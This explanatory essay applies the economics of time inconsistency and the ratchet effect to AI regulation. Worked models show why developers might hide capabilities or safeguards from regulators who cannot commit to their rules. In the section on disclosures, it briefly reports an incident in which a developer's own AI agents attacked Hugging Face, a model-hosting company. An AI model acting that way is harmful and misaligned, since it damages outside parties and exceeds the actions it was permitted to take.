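# Time inconsistency and the ratchet effect in regulating AI developers

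## What do "ratchet effect" and "time inconsistency" mean for an AI regulator?

Time inconsistency means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the one the policymaker wants to carry out when the time comes. The ratchet effect means that a firm or worker holds back performance or information because good results today would lead to harder demands later. Economists developed both ideas for other purposes, mainly to study monetary policy, Soviet planning, factory pay and utility regulation. The ideas are relevant to AI because governments get much of their information about the most capable general-purpose AI models from the companies that train them, here called developers.

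In early August 2026 one of those companies, OpenAI, spent a few days testing an unreleased model, Astra, on coding and cybersecurity. On the evening of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber ability, the highest level on its own scale. The public had no access to Astra and could not have found this out. OpenAI announced the result the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing the importance of transparency. Anthropic, a rival developer, had made a similar choice in April. It spent several weeks using its Claude Mythos Preview model to hunt for software flaws, found thousands that the software's makers did not know about, and then made this public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company gave the model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity firms.

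Either company could have kept quiet. A developer can use a strong model internally for months, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that companies might make their leading models much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing, which would leave policymakers with less reason to act and lead to a sharper shock later. Outsiders also can't count how often developers stay silent, because they see only the cases in which one spoke up.

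Even if the law requires little of the developer on the day of the discovery, the developer still has to think about the next law, which officials will write after reading the developer's announcement. The same worry arises in much older examples.

### Houses on a flood plain

The standard account of time inconsistency comes from the economists Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government wants people to stay away, and they would if they believed it would never put up levees. But people know that the government will protect the houses once there are enough of them, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees.

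In an invented example, fifty households would each gain 1 from living on a flood plain behind levees and lose 3 from living there without them. Levees cost 80. The total for society is 0 if nobody moves in, −150 if the houses are built without levees, and 50 − 80 = −30 if they are built with levees. Before any houses are built, the government's best policy is to announce that it will never build levees, because households that believe this will stay away. Once the houses are there, the government does better by building levees, since −30 is better than −150. Each household can predict this, so it moves in expecting to gain 1.

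Nobody in the story is stupid, greedy or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem survives even when everyone agrees on the goal and the policymaker knows exactly what its actions will do. It arises because the households decide early, on the strength of what they expect, and the government decides late, when their decision is already a fact. At that point the government has no reason to count the effect that its expected behaviour had on them. (The vocabulary is a little perverse. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at every date given what has already happened, so in their terms the levees are consistent and the better plan is not.)

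Their other short example is patents. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everybody use it freely, but inventors who expect this will not invent. On the flood plain the government ends up too soft, whereas with patents the danger is that it will take too much from inventors. In both cases it would gain from commitment, the ability to bind its own future choices so that others can rely on them. The alternative is discretion, the freedom to reset a rule later in light of what has been learned.

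A regulator can commit to a flexible rule as well as a rigid one. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances ("no flood relief, period") from conditional rules, which set out in advance a different response for each circumstance. Many of the rules proposed for AI are conditional.

### The seamstress and the Soviet plant

The ratchet effect also requires private information, meaning something the firm or worker knows and the other side does not. Suppose a seamstress earns $1 a shirt and normally makes 100 shirts a week (the numbers are again invented). She could make 140, but would want $20 to make up for the extra effort. If she does it and the rate stays the same, she comes out $20 ahead that week. But the manager now knows that 140 is possible and cuts the rate to 70 cents. From then on, 140 shirts bring in $98, worth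 $78 to her after the effort, so she is $22 a week worse off than if she had never shown her speed. Going back to 100 shirts would bring in only $70.

Workers understood the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, quote an older textbook on the traditional belief among workers that management will not keep paying a high rate to people who earn well above the standard. They also repeat a colleague's story about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

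Soviet factories had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, a manager who met the plant's annual output target received a bonus worth 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary, and a larger one for beating the target. Planners then based next year's target on this year's result, a practice called "planning from the achieved level", without increasing the plant's supply of materials to match. A very good year therefore made the next bonus less likely, so managers stopped near the target even when they could have produced more. Some saved the spare materials or traded them for favours, while others made extra goods, left them out of their reports and sold them unofficially. During perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s, the government tried to reduce the problem by lengthening the plan to five years, but this failed because the bonus still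 depended mainly on the annual targets.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance to set future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning. He analysed how an enterprise weighs a reward now against a harder target later when the planner revises targets by a fixed rule. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought a fixed rule unrealistic because planners seldom commit to a procedure for revising targets. In their model, the planner sees the output and then chooses again. An AI regulator is more like that planner, because officials are still working out what they should ask for.

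### How the two problems fit together

In the patent example, an inventor spends money on an invention, and the government is then tempted to take the benefit. Similarly, a firm that discloses information can't take it back, and the regulator is then tempted to use it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator that could commit would do best to offer the firm the same terms in both periods, which means promising to ignore in the second period what it learned in the first. But after the first period, the regulator knows whether the firm is efficient and would do better to act on that knowledge. The promise is therefore time-inconsistent, and because the firm doesn't believe it, the firm has a reason to look less efficient than it is.

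In this form, the ratchet effect is time inconsistency plus private information. If the regulator can commit, a firm still benefits from knowing more than the regulator does (economists call this an information rent), but it has no extra reason to hide information now because of how the regulator might use it later. *When Piece Rates Work* describes a case close to this in Lancashire cotton spinning, where employers and workers negotiated lists of fixed piece rates, community standards kept both sides to them, and the workers did not hold back.

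The ratchet effect requires private information, but time inconsistency can arise without it. In the flood plain example, everyone can see the houses. Similarly, a government might announce that it will order any inadequately protected AI model off the market. A developer openly releases one anyway, and hospitals and banks come to rely on it. Withdrawing the model would now hurt its users, so the government settles for a weaker measure. The developer could foresee this, and neither side had any private information.

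The older examples are misleading in one respect, because a manager who cuts a piece rate does little more than move money from the worker to the firm. By contrast, a regulator that tightens the rules for a model that can break into well-protected systems protects people who are not party to the bargain. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator should promise to ignore the information it learns. For an AI regulator, that would often be a terrible promise, since the point of learning about a dangerous capability is to do something about it. A useful commitment would have to be narrower than "we will never act on what you tell us", but it is hard to decide how much narrower.

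### The order of moves

Stripped down, the game between a regulator and a developer has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a rule, for instance that models above a certain level of ability need certain safeguards.
2. The developer, which knows its own test results and costs, decides what to build, how hard to test it and what to reveal.
3. The regulator sees the response and revises its opinion of the developer.
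4. The regulator keeps the rule or replaces it.
5. The developer complies with whatever rule now stands, or gives up the product.

This is a leader–follower game in which the leader, the regulator, gets a second move. If the game stopped after step 2, the developer would only have to consider the cost of complying with the announced rule. Because of step 4, it also has to predict how the regulator will respond to its behaviour, and it works backwards from that prediction to decide what to do. The formal models in the next section show how much the developer hides as a result.

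Laffont and Tirole give two reasons why the regulator cannot simply give up its second move. The first is political, since an administration cannot bind its successors. The second is that people cannot write a contract about things they cannot foresee, particularly new technologies that are costly or impossible to describe in advance. AI fits that description about as well as anything a government regulates.

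### What a developer can reveal, and to whom

The information at stake in step 2 is of several kinds, and each invites a different harder demand:

- Results of capability tests, such as the August announcement about Astra. A high score can move a model into a stricter class, or persuade officials that they need a stricter class.
- Safeguards, meaning what the developer does to prevent misuse or loss of control, how well it works and what it costs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day the company released Astra, paired the model's cyber level with an account of strengthened protections. Officials who see that one developer can manage a protection may require it of everybody.
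- Incidents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covered both the Astra finding and an incident in which the company's own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident is evidence that the existing precautions failed.
- Changes to a model after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes thresholds at which a change would trigger disclosure, and predicts that companies will resist parts of the idea because it raises their compliance costs and exposes them to more audits.

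Safeguards fit the economists' models most closely. In Laffont and Tirole, the firm has hidden information about how cheaply it can do the job, and a developer that shows it can protect a model at low cost is in the position of the fast seamstress. Test results fit less well, because a high score also attracts customers. At launch, OpenAI presented Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed and also reported that it had reached the Critical level. A developer may be eager to show that a model writes excellent software but much less eager to show that it writes excellent attacks, although the two skills overlap a good deal.

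Who receives the information also matters. In the scheme in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), developers send safety-critical information to government and to one another, and independent experts in universities and civil society receive the key parts and advise both government and developers. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds incident databases and special information-sharing arrangements with government. A confidential report reaches a few officials, while a public post reaches officials, rivals, customers and attackers at once. Either is voluntary disclosure when no law requires it. The section on commitment covers what present laws require.

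Outsiders can sometimes find things out for themselves, but developers partly control that too. *Silent Updates* cites Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to its Claude models under a clause against competing products. Press reports at the time linked the decision to benchmarking.

Many of these disclosures depend on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stricter safeguards apply. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes such rules as "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model until they are ready. The primer's example is a model that could coach a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely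 to steal it. Companies can adopt such commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them.

OpenAI set its own threshold for Astra. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that the model met it. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for such a model during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the new protections might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

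If crossing a threshold brings known burdens, a developer has some reason to stay below it, or appear to, even if the regulator keeps every promise. The Carnegie primer points out that a model can seem to lack a dangerous ability in one set of tests and show it when somebody prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it more tools, so a developer that tests half-heartedly may honestly report that it found nothing. When the regulator can't commit to its rules, the developer also fears that after it reports crossing the threshold, the regulator will lower the threshold the next year or make the developer's voluntary safeguards the minimum.

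## Why would a firm hide its ability from a regulator that cannot commit?

A regulator that can't promise to ignore what it learns could still try to pay the firm enough at the start to make up for the harder terms that will follow, so that the firm has no reason to hide its ability. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this usually fails because a payment large enough to make an able firm reveal itself is often large enough to make a less able firm pretend to be able, collect the money and leave.

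### A project bought twice

In the model, a firm carries out the same valuable project in each of two periods. The project costs

c = β − e

where β is the firm's type, meaning its hidden characteristic, and e is the effort its manager puts into cutting costs. A low β means an efficient firm. The manager knows β, which stays the same in both periods. The regulator knows only the range in which β lies and how likely each value is. It sees the final cost c and nothing else, so it can't tell a good firm that took things easy from a poor firm that worked hard.

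The regulator pays the cost and adds a reward, s. The manager gains s minus ψ(e), where ψ(e) is the burden of effort e in money terms. Each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The firm can quit in either period and get zero. The regulator cares about the manager's welfare as well as the public's, but the taxes that fund the reward do some damage, so a reward of 1 costs society more than 1. The regulator therefore wants to pay the firm as little as it can.

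If the regulator knew β, it would ask for effort up to the point where one more unit burdened the manager by exactly as much as it saved, and it would pay just enough to cover the burden, so the firm would make no profit.

But the regulator doesn't know β, and an efficient firm can always match the cost of a less efficient one with less work. To stop it from doing this, the regulator has to leave the efficient firm some profit, called the information rent. The regulator can shrink this rent by giving less efficient firms easier targets, because copying them then saves less work. In the best one-period contract, the most efficient firm works at the ideal level, the others work somewhat less, and the least efficient firm that takes part earns no profit. Under a common assumption about how types are distributed, each type ends up at a different cost, so the regulator learns which type it has.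 This is called a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, different types act alike, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

With only one period, the firm loses nothing by revealing its ability, because the regulator learns the truth too late to use it. In the two-period version, the regulator pays the first reward after seeing the firm's cost. It then writes the second contract that is best for itself given what it learned from that cost, and the firm accepts or quits.

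### If the regulator could promise

In the working-paper version of the article, Laffont and Tirole explain why a regulator that can commit gains nothing by varying the terms, and so repeats the best one-period contract. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight both sides put on the second period relative to the first. A plan with contract A now and contract B later is worth the same to everybody as a one-period lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1+δ) and B with probability δ/(1+δ). A steady contract at the average cost and average payment is better than the lottery because the burden of effort grows faster than the effort. If the burden is e²/2, an effort of 0.6 in one period and 1.4 in the other gives the manager a total burden of 0.18 + 0.98 = 1.16, compared with 1.00 for an effort of 1 in both.

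By the second period the firm has revealed its type, but the regulator must keep paying an efficient firm a rent it could now cut, or keep giving an inefficient firm a target it knows is too easy.

### Two firms and one reward

Suppose a firm's β is either 2 or 2.4, and effort e imposes a burden of e²/2 on its manager, so the efficient level of effort is 1. The regulator wants both types of firm to work at that level in the first period. The efficient firm should then deliver the project at a cost of 1.0 and the inefficient firm at 1.4, with a burden of 0.5 on the manager in each case.

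In a single period, the regulator pays the inefficient firm 0.5, and the firm breaks even. The efficient firm could also deliver at a cost of 1.4, with an effort of only 0.6 and a burden of 0.18, and keep a profit of 0.32. To get it to deliver at a cost of 1.0, the regulator has to leave it at least that much profit, so it pays 0.82. The inefficient firm would need an effort of 1.4 to earn the 0.82. That would burden it by 0.98 and leave it with a loss of 0.16, so it continues to deliver at a cost of 1.4.

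In a two-period version, the regulator writes a new contract in the second period. A firm that delivered at 1.0 has shown that it is efficient, so the regulator offers it only 0.5 to do the same again, which leaves it no profit. If it had delivered at 1.4, the regulator would have thought it inefficient and offered 0.5 for another 1.4, and the firm would have made another 0.32. By revealing its efficiency, the firm therefore loses 0.32 in the second period, worth 0.32δ today. The regulator has to add this to the first-period reward, which rises to 0.82 + 0.32δ.

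This larger reward attracts the inefficient firm. If it works hard enough to deliver at 1.0, it ends the first period with 0.82 + 0.32δ − 0.98, or 0.32δ − 0.16. In the second period the regulator, believing the firm is efficient, offers 0.5 for another project at 1.0. Accepting would lose the firm 0.48, so it quits and gets zero, the same as it would have earned in that period by being honest. Lying is therefore profitable, and separation fails, whenever δ is above 0.5. With δ at 0.9, the first reward is 1.108 and the inefficient firm makes 0.128 by taking it and quitting. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this the "take the money and run" strategy.

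Under commitment, the efficient firm earns the same total, but in instalments of 0.32 per period. The regulator pays 0.82 each time the firm delivers at 1.0, and an inefficient firm that did the same would lose 0.16 each time. Without commitment, the firm doesn't believe it will get the second instalment, so the regulator has to pay both at once to a firm that is free to leave.

The regulator can also push the two firms' costs further apart, which makes the efficient firm harder to copy. With these numbers, separation works if 0.4 times the gap between the two costs is at least 0.32δ. At the efficient effort levels the gap is 0.4, which again gives the limit of δ = 0.5. With δ at 0.9 the gap has to be 0.72, and the regulator can get it by having the efficient firm work at 1.16 and the inefficient one at 0.84. The efficient firm then works a little more than it should and the inefficient one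 a little less. So with two types that are reasonably far apart, the regulator can learn which type a firm is with only a modest distortion of effort.

### Many types, close together

This solution fails when the firm's type can lie anywhere in a continuous range. Laffont and Tirole's Proposition 1 states that no first-period contract then makes every type reveal itself.

Suppose the first contract is a fixed price, so the firm keeps every unit it saves. If there were only one period, each type would choose an effort of 1 and end up with a different cost. If a firm instead copies one that is less efficient by some amount d, it works slightly less than its ideal and loses d²/2 today. Next period the regulator offers it the terms meant for the less efficient firm, which earn it d − d²/2.

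| How much weaker the copied firm is (d) | Loss today | Gain next period, before discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.00995 |

A firm that tells the smallest lie in the table gains about 200 times what it loses, so even a firm that cares very little about the future will tell it. The loss is so small because the firm starts from its best choice, and small changes from there hardly reduce its payoff. The gain does not shrink in the same way, since a firm that appears 0.01 less able than it is saves about 0.01 of work next time.

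A steeper reward can stop firms from understating their efficiency, but it makes every firm want to overstate it. If the regulator pays an extra 0.01δ to a firm that looks 0.01 more efficient, understating is no longer profitable. But a firm can now work slightly too hard, at a loss of 0.00005, and collect the extra 0.01δ. It loses nothing next period, because it can quit, and an honest firm would have earned nothing then either.

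The proof turns these two temptations into a contradiction. Let g be the rate at which a firm's first-period profit changes as it moves from its own cost towards that of a slightly less efficient firm. If the firm has no wish to copy a slightly more efficient neighbour, g can't be negative, since otherwise moving the other way would pay. If it has no wish to copy a slightly less efficient neighbour, then g + δ can't be positive, because the move also earns it a rent next period at a rate of 1, worth δ today. So g has to be at least zero and also no more than −δ. No number satisfies both unless the firm ignores the future altogether. (Before this step, Laffont and Tirole show that in any separating outcome less efficient firms must have higher costs. The cost schedule is then smooth almost everywhere, which allows them to talk about rates of change.)

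Signalling models, such as Spence's account of education as a way of proving one's ability, do have fully separating outcomes, and Laffont and Tirole explain why this model does not. In a signalling model, a person gains about as much by seeming slightly better than they are as they would lose by seeming slightly worse, and a contract can balance the two. Here a firm gains by seeming worse than it is, and it loses nothing by seeming better because it can quit.

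A long list of separate types gives almost the same result as a continuous range. In the example above, any two neighbouring types that are d apart need a gap between their costs of at least δ(1 − d/2) if both are to reveal themselves. This gap barely depends on how close the types are. With δ at 0.9, five evenly spaced types between 2 and 2.4 would need costs spread over about 3.4, and forty-one types would need a spread of about 36, although the best and worst firms differ by only 0.4. Laffont and Tirole prove a general version. With a finite number of types, separation may be feasible, but the costs it requires grow without limit as the types get closer together, and no sensible regulator would pay for that.

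The regulator's best alternative depends on how uncertain it is about the firm's type. When the range of types is narrow, Laffont and Tirole find that the best scheme involves a great deal of pooling, and the simplest candidate is one cost target for all firms. A single target does little harm when firms hardly differ. Separating any of them requires cost levels a fixed distance apart, however similar the firms are, so at most one level can be close to efficient. They couldn't rule out a scheme in which types alternate between cost levels without end, though it also involves a lot of pooling. In the working paper, they argue that a regulator would in practice prefer the single target because it still works despite small mistakes, while the more complicated scheme requires very exact knowledge of the game.

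A single target lets the efficient firm hide its ability and slack, but it makes the inefficient firm work too hard. If the regulator sets both firms in the example a target of 1.2, the efficient firm's effort is 0.8 and the inefficient firm's is 1.2, which is more than would be efficient even if the regulator knew everything. In the case that Laffont and Tirole work out in full, with evenly spread types and an effort burden of e²/2, average effort in the first period is the same as under commitment, so the average alone would not reveal the problem.

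### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the firm's efficiency lasts. If β were drawn afresh each period, the regulator could learn nothing about tomorrow's cost from today's, and the firm would have nothing to hide. Laffont and Tirole show that even when efficiency is only almost constant, a single target still beats any scheme that separates the types.

Laffont and Tirole note that pooling is also more likely when the regulator is impatient. Officials who expect to leave before the second period are even less willing to pay for the information, since somebody else will use it.

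The result also depends on the regulator being the only one who acts on what the firm reveals. In a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, a manager works in a competitive labour market, and employers bid more for managers who have done well. Those managers try to prove that they are good. The firm in Laffont and Tirole's model gains nothing outside the relationship from its first-period result, so it may try to prove the opposite. (Holmström's managers also don't know their own ability at the start, and that changes the problem too.)

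Laffont and Tirole conclude that a regulator that cannot commit can give firms only weak incentives to cut costs. This result depends heavily on the firm's freedom to quit. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, finds that the freedom to quit causes problems even when neither side knows at first how hard the job is and the worker's only secret is how hard they tried.

### A bonus that makes hiding expensive

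A few years earlier, Freixas and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion with two types of firm and a simpler contract. Their central planner pays every firm the same lump sum plus the same bonus for each unit of output. To pass for a weak firm, a productive one must cut its output to the weak firm's level and give up the bonus on the difference, so a larger bonus makes hiding more expensive.

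Whether the productive firm hides depends on how much it loses this period by hiding and how much it can expect to earn next period if the planner takes it for weak. When the loss is greater than the largest possible gain, both firms reveal themselves. When the loss is small, they pool, choosing the same output. In between, the productive firm hides at random some of the time, so a planner who sees low output suspects a weak firm but cannot be sure.

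In their worked example, a unit of output is worth s to the planner after allowing for the cost of public money, and a planner with full information would pay a bonus of exactly s. Getting both firms to reveal their productivity takes a bonus of at least s multiplied by the square root of δ·H/(H − L), where H and L are the productivities of the two firms. With δ = 0.9, the planner has to pay about 1.34 times what the output is worth if the good firm is twice as productive as the weak one, and about 2.1 times if it is only a quarter more productive. Again, firms that are nearly alike cost more to tell apart, and there is less to gain from doing so.

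So the planner often accepts some hiding. Freixas and colleagues show that when hiding gets steadily costlier as the bonus rises, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus in a one-off relationship, so the planner starts out generous in order to learn. If the future matters little enough, the one-off bonus already gets the firm to reveal its ability.

The planner can also set terms so harsh that the weak firm shuts down. The productive firm could then pass for weak only by producing nothing, which makes imitation much less attractive. Freixas and colleagues show that eliminating these "lame ducks" to discourage imitation can be the best policy over two periods, even though the planner would keep both firms running in a one-period relationship.

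Revelation is possible here for two reasons. First, there are only two types, so the productive firm has no near neighbour that it can copy at almost no cost. Second, the single bonus removes the payment that the inefficient firm took and left with in the earlier example. The inefficient firm faces the same terms as everyone else and already produces the amount that suits it best under them, so it has no reason to imitate the productive firm.

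Freixas and colleagues also point out that the planner would always prefer to commit, since at worst it could commit to doing what it would have done anyway. But if it expects to learn other things later, it would have to specify in advance how each would change the terms.

### Taking away the exit

The inefficient firm in the two-firm example gained from lying only because it could leave before the second period. Baron and Besanko (1987), in *Commitment and Fairness in a Dynamic Regulatory Relationship*, propose a "fairness" arrangement that removes this option. The firm agrees not to quit in later periods, provided the regulator lets it earn a profit of at least zero given the type it revealed earlier.

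With the same numbers and δ = 0.9, an inefficient firm that poses as efficient makes 0.128 in the first period. In the second period it has to stay and deliver at 1.0 for a reward of 0.5. An efficient firm would break even on those terms, but the inefficient firm needs an effort of 1.4 and loses 0.48, or 0.432 after discounting. Overall it would lose about 0.30, so it doesn't lie. For any δ, it would lose 0.16 × (1 + δ) by lying, the same as if the regulator had full commitment.

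The regulator promises much less here than it would by agreeing to ignore everything it learns. It still uses what it has learned, and in this example it still takes the efficient firm's entire rent in the second period. It gives up only the right to push a firm's rent below zero, judged by what the firm showed earlier. According to Laffont and Tirole's summary of the paper, the arrangement makes full separation feasible in the first period. The regulator doesn't always want full separation, but it always wants to separate the types at the most efficient end of the range. Baron and Besanko also give an example in which both the regulator and the firm prefer the fairness arrangement to a policy that is feasible without any commitment.

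How useful this is depends on whether the firm can credibly promise to stay. A water company can hardly leave, because its pipes are in the ground. A company that could drop one product and move its staff to another would be harder to hold to the deal. The regulator would also need to be able to tell whether its terms allowed the firm to break even.

### A relationship without a last period

Two-period models make the future artificially short. Gerardi and Maestri study an employer and a worker who may deal with each other forever under one-period contracts. The worker produces output of quality between 0 and 1 and privately knows whether their cost per unit of quality is low or high. If the worker rejects every contract on offer, the relationship ends permanently.

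A low-cost worker who reveals the truth earns only their outside option from then on. By posing as high-cost, the worker would earn, in each future period, the difference between the two costs multiplied by q, the quality that the employer efficiently asks of a high-cost worker. In units of that cost difference, these future earnings are worth q × δ/(1 − δ) today. The employer can offer this amount as a reward without attracting high-cost workers only if the qualities in the two contracts differ by at least that much, and they can't differ by more than 1. The employer therefore can't separate the workers while keeping both kinds on once δ is above 1/(1 + q). If q is 0.6, the limit is 0.625. At δ = 0.9, the future earnings are worth 5.4, more than five times the largest possible difference in quality.

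Gerardi and Maestri show that only two outcomes remain as both sides become very patient. Suppose the most an employer can earn per period is 10 from a worker it knows to be low-cost and 6 from one it knows to be high-cost. It can offer a contract that a high-cost worker would just accept. Both types then take it, and the employer earns 6 every period without learning which type it has. Or it can offer only the low-cost worker's contract. A high-cost worker then leaves at once, so the employer earns 10 per period if the worker is low-cost and nothing otherwise. The second option is better when the probability of a low-cost worker is above 60%. More elaborate schemes, in which workers' choices gradually reveal some information, gain the employer nothing in the limit.

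An employer that could commit would also dismiss the high-cost worker if it were confident enough of having a low-cost one, but its threshold would be higher than 60%. So over a range of probabilities above 60%, high-cost workers lose their jobs only because the employer can't commit. Below 60%, the low-cost worker keeps the job and a permanent rent, and does lower-quality work than they could.

When the parties are less patient, the employer does learn whether the worker is low-cost within a limited number of periods. It can offer two contracts in each period, and the low-cost worker picks the more demanding one only some of the time. Earlier two-period models also found this kind of gradual revelation. Gerardi and Maestri show that it disappears when the relationship goes on indefinitely and both sides care enough about the future.

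Their bleak result depends on a refusal ending the relationship. If the two sides can negotiate again after a refusal, the ratchet effect can largely disappear. When the parties are patient, many equilibria are then possible, including some in which the employer does almost as well as it would with commitment. Gerardi and Maestri build these from the case in which the employer knows the worker's cost. In that case, a worker who accepts a low offer can expect to get nothing extra from then on, so the worker refuses low offers and the employer gains nothing by making them. The worker's ability to refuse and still return substitutes for a contract that the parties could not write. Bad equilibria also exist, however, so the parties may not reach one of the better ones.

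### Learning in bad times

In the models so far, the value of the work is also constant. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) let that value rise and fall, and both sides can see the changes. The employer can then sometimes learn about the worker even when it would learn nothing if the value were constant.

In a two-period example of this kind, the job is worth 10 to the employer in good times and 4 in bad times. Doing it costs the worker either 2 or 6, and only the worker knows which. The second period matters twice as much as the first, and fewer than half of workers have the lower cost. A worker can turn down an offer in the first period and still receive another in the second.

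If times are good in the first period, the employer offers 6, both kinds of worker accept and the employer learns nothing. If times are bad, only a low-cost worker is worth employing. To get a low-cost worker to accept, and so reveal their cost, the employer has to make up for what they could have earned by refusing. A low-cost worker who refuses will earn 6 for work that costs 2 if times turn good, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of good times is one in eight, this prospect is worth 2 × 1/8 × 4 = 1, so a wage of 3 is enough. High-cost workers won't work for 3, so the employer gets work worth 4 for a wage of 3 and learns which kind of worker it has. But if the chance of good times is three in four, the prospect is worth 6 and the wage would have to be 8. The employer can't learn anything at that wage, because a high-cost worker would also accept it and then refuse any later offer.

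An employer can pay a worker less to reveal private information when the future looks poor, because the worker then has less to protect. In the version with an unlimited number of periods, the employer may learn gradually over successive bad spells, and may eventually find out everything and earn as much as if it had known from the start. Learning can also stop partway. Acharya and Ortner contrast this with the case in which conditions never change, where the employer never learns anything if the parties are patient enough.

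The gradual learning in Acharya and Ortner's model depends on shocks that both sides observe, and on a worker whose cost stays fixed while conditions change. Acharya and Ortner also consider only the equilibria that are best for the employer at each stage, given that it can't commit, so their results describe an employer that uses its opportunities well. Two employers with identical workers and the same average conditions may permanently differ in how much they know about their workers, because one of them had its bad years early on.

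## Why do regulators go back on their own rules, and how do firms respond?

Regulators in the models so far break their promises by asking for more, but a regulator can also break a promise by asking for less. Regulators announce many safety and environmental standards several years ahead so that firms have time to prepare. If the firms aren't ready when the date arrives, enforcing the standard may do society more harm than good, which gives the regulator a reason to relax it. A firm that foresees this can avoid the expense of preparing, even if it has no private information, unlike the firms with hidden types.

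### A standard with a deadline

*Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) models a firm that can meet a standard in two ways. It can invest in a better product before the deadline, or it can make up the shortfall in a hurry afterwards, as a carmaker does when it changes the mix of cars it sells to meet a fuel-economy standard. F units of early improvement cost aF², and H units of late improvement cost bH², where b is usually larger than a. Society values each unit at v, but the firm gains nothing from the improvement, so it only wants to keep its costs down.

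Suppose that a is 1, b is 2 and v is 4, so each unit of improvement brings a benefit of 4. One more unit of early improvement costs about 2F, so early work is worth doing until F reaches 2. One more unit of late improvement costs about 4H, so late work is worth doing until H reaches 1. The best standard is therefore 3. Its benefits are 12, and it costs 4 for the early work and 2 for the late work, so welfare is 6.

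Suppose the firm has done nothing by the deadline. Meeting the standard of 3 would then mean making all three units late, at a cost of 18. They are worth only 12, so society would lose 6. If the regulator cuts the standard to 1 instead, society gains 4 − 2 = 2, so a regulator who cares about welfare will do this. It will ask for one late unit whatever the firm did earlier, because early work doesn't make late work any cheaper. Early investment therefore saves the firm nothing, and a firm that is certain of relief won't invest. Welfare falls from 6 to 2, and so do the firm's costs. Like the households on the flood plain, the firm gains by giving the government a reason to break its word.

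### Doubt about who decides

On this logic no firm would ever prepare for a standard, yet Kleit points out that American carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s, after loud complaints and some delay. He explains this by the firm's uncertainty about who will make the decision. A legislature sets the standard and creates a bureau to enforce it. The legislators who oversee the bureau tend to be those who wanted the standard most, and they influence its budget, so the bureau always prefers to enforce. The president considers the welfare of the whole country and would sometimes grant relief, but is busy with other things and may have no power over the bureau except to hire and fire its head. (Kleit calls a president who can overrule the bureau "strong", although a strong president makes for a weak rule.)

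Suppose the firm thinks there is an even chance that the president can grant relief. Investing F early costs it F². If relief comes, it then has to make one late unit at a cost of 2. Otherwise it has to make 3 − F late units at a cost of 2(3 − F)². Its expected cost is F² + 1 + (3 − F)², which is lowest when F is 1.5. The firm therefore still makes three quarters of the ideal investment, and welfare averages 5.5. It would invest 1.8 if the chance of relief were one in four, and 1 if it were three in four. Doubt about enforcement does limited damage until the firm is nearly sure of relief.

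Reputation strengthens enforcement further when the firm and the government interact more than once. If the president grants relief in the first period, the firm learns that this president can do so and invests nothing in the second. A president who can grant relief may therefore let the bureau enforce the rule, so that the firm remains unsure whether relief is possible.

With the same numbers, granting relief to a firm that has invested F brings society an immediate gain of 2(2 − F)², which is 8 if the firm has invested nothing and 0.5 if it has invested 1.5. But the president then loses next period's early investment. A firm that still sees an even chance of relief would invest 1.5 again, which is worth 4 × 1.5 − 1.5² = 3.75 to society, or 3.6 today if the discount factor is 0.96. The president therefore refuses relief when the immediate gain is less than 3.6, which happens when the firm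 has invested more than about 0.66.

This gives the firm a reason either to meet the standard or to miss it by a long way. If it falls slightly short, even a president who has the power to grant relief will refuse. To be sure of relief from such a president, the firm must invest no more than about 0.61. (If it invested between 0.61 and 0.66, the president would have to grant relief at random. Kleit admits that this may be unrealistic, but the firm never chooses to invest such an amount.) The firm therefore chooses between complying, by investing 2, and holding out, by investing 0.61. When the chance of a relief-granting president is 50%, its expected costs over the two periods are about 11.3 if it complies and 10.9 if it holds out, so it holds out. When the chance is 40%, complying costs 11.5 and holding out costs 12.2, so it complies.

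Kleit calculated how likely a relief-granting president can be before the firm stops complying. With these costs, the limit is 46.6%. It drops to 16.8% if the president gives next period a weight of only about 0.19, perhaps because an election is near. Across all his cases, it ranges from 54.5% down to about 15%. Making late compliance more expensive doesn't help much, and over part of the range it makes matters worse, because the higher cost deters the government from enforcing the rule as well as the firm from delaying.

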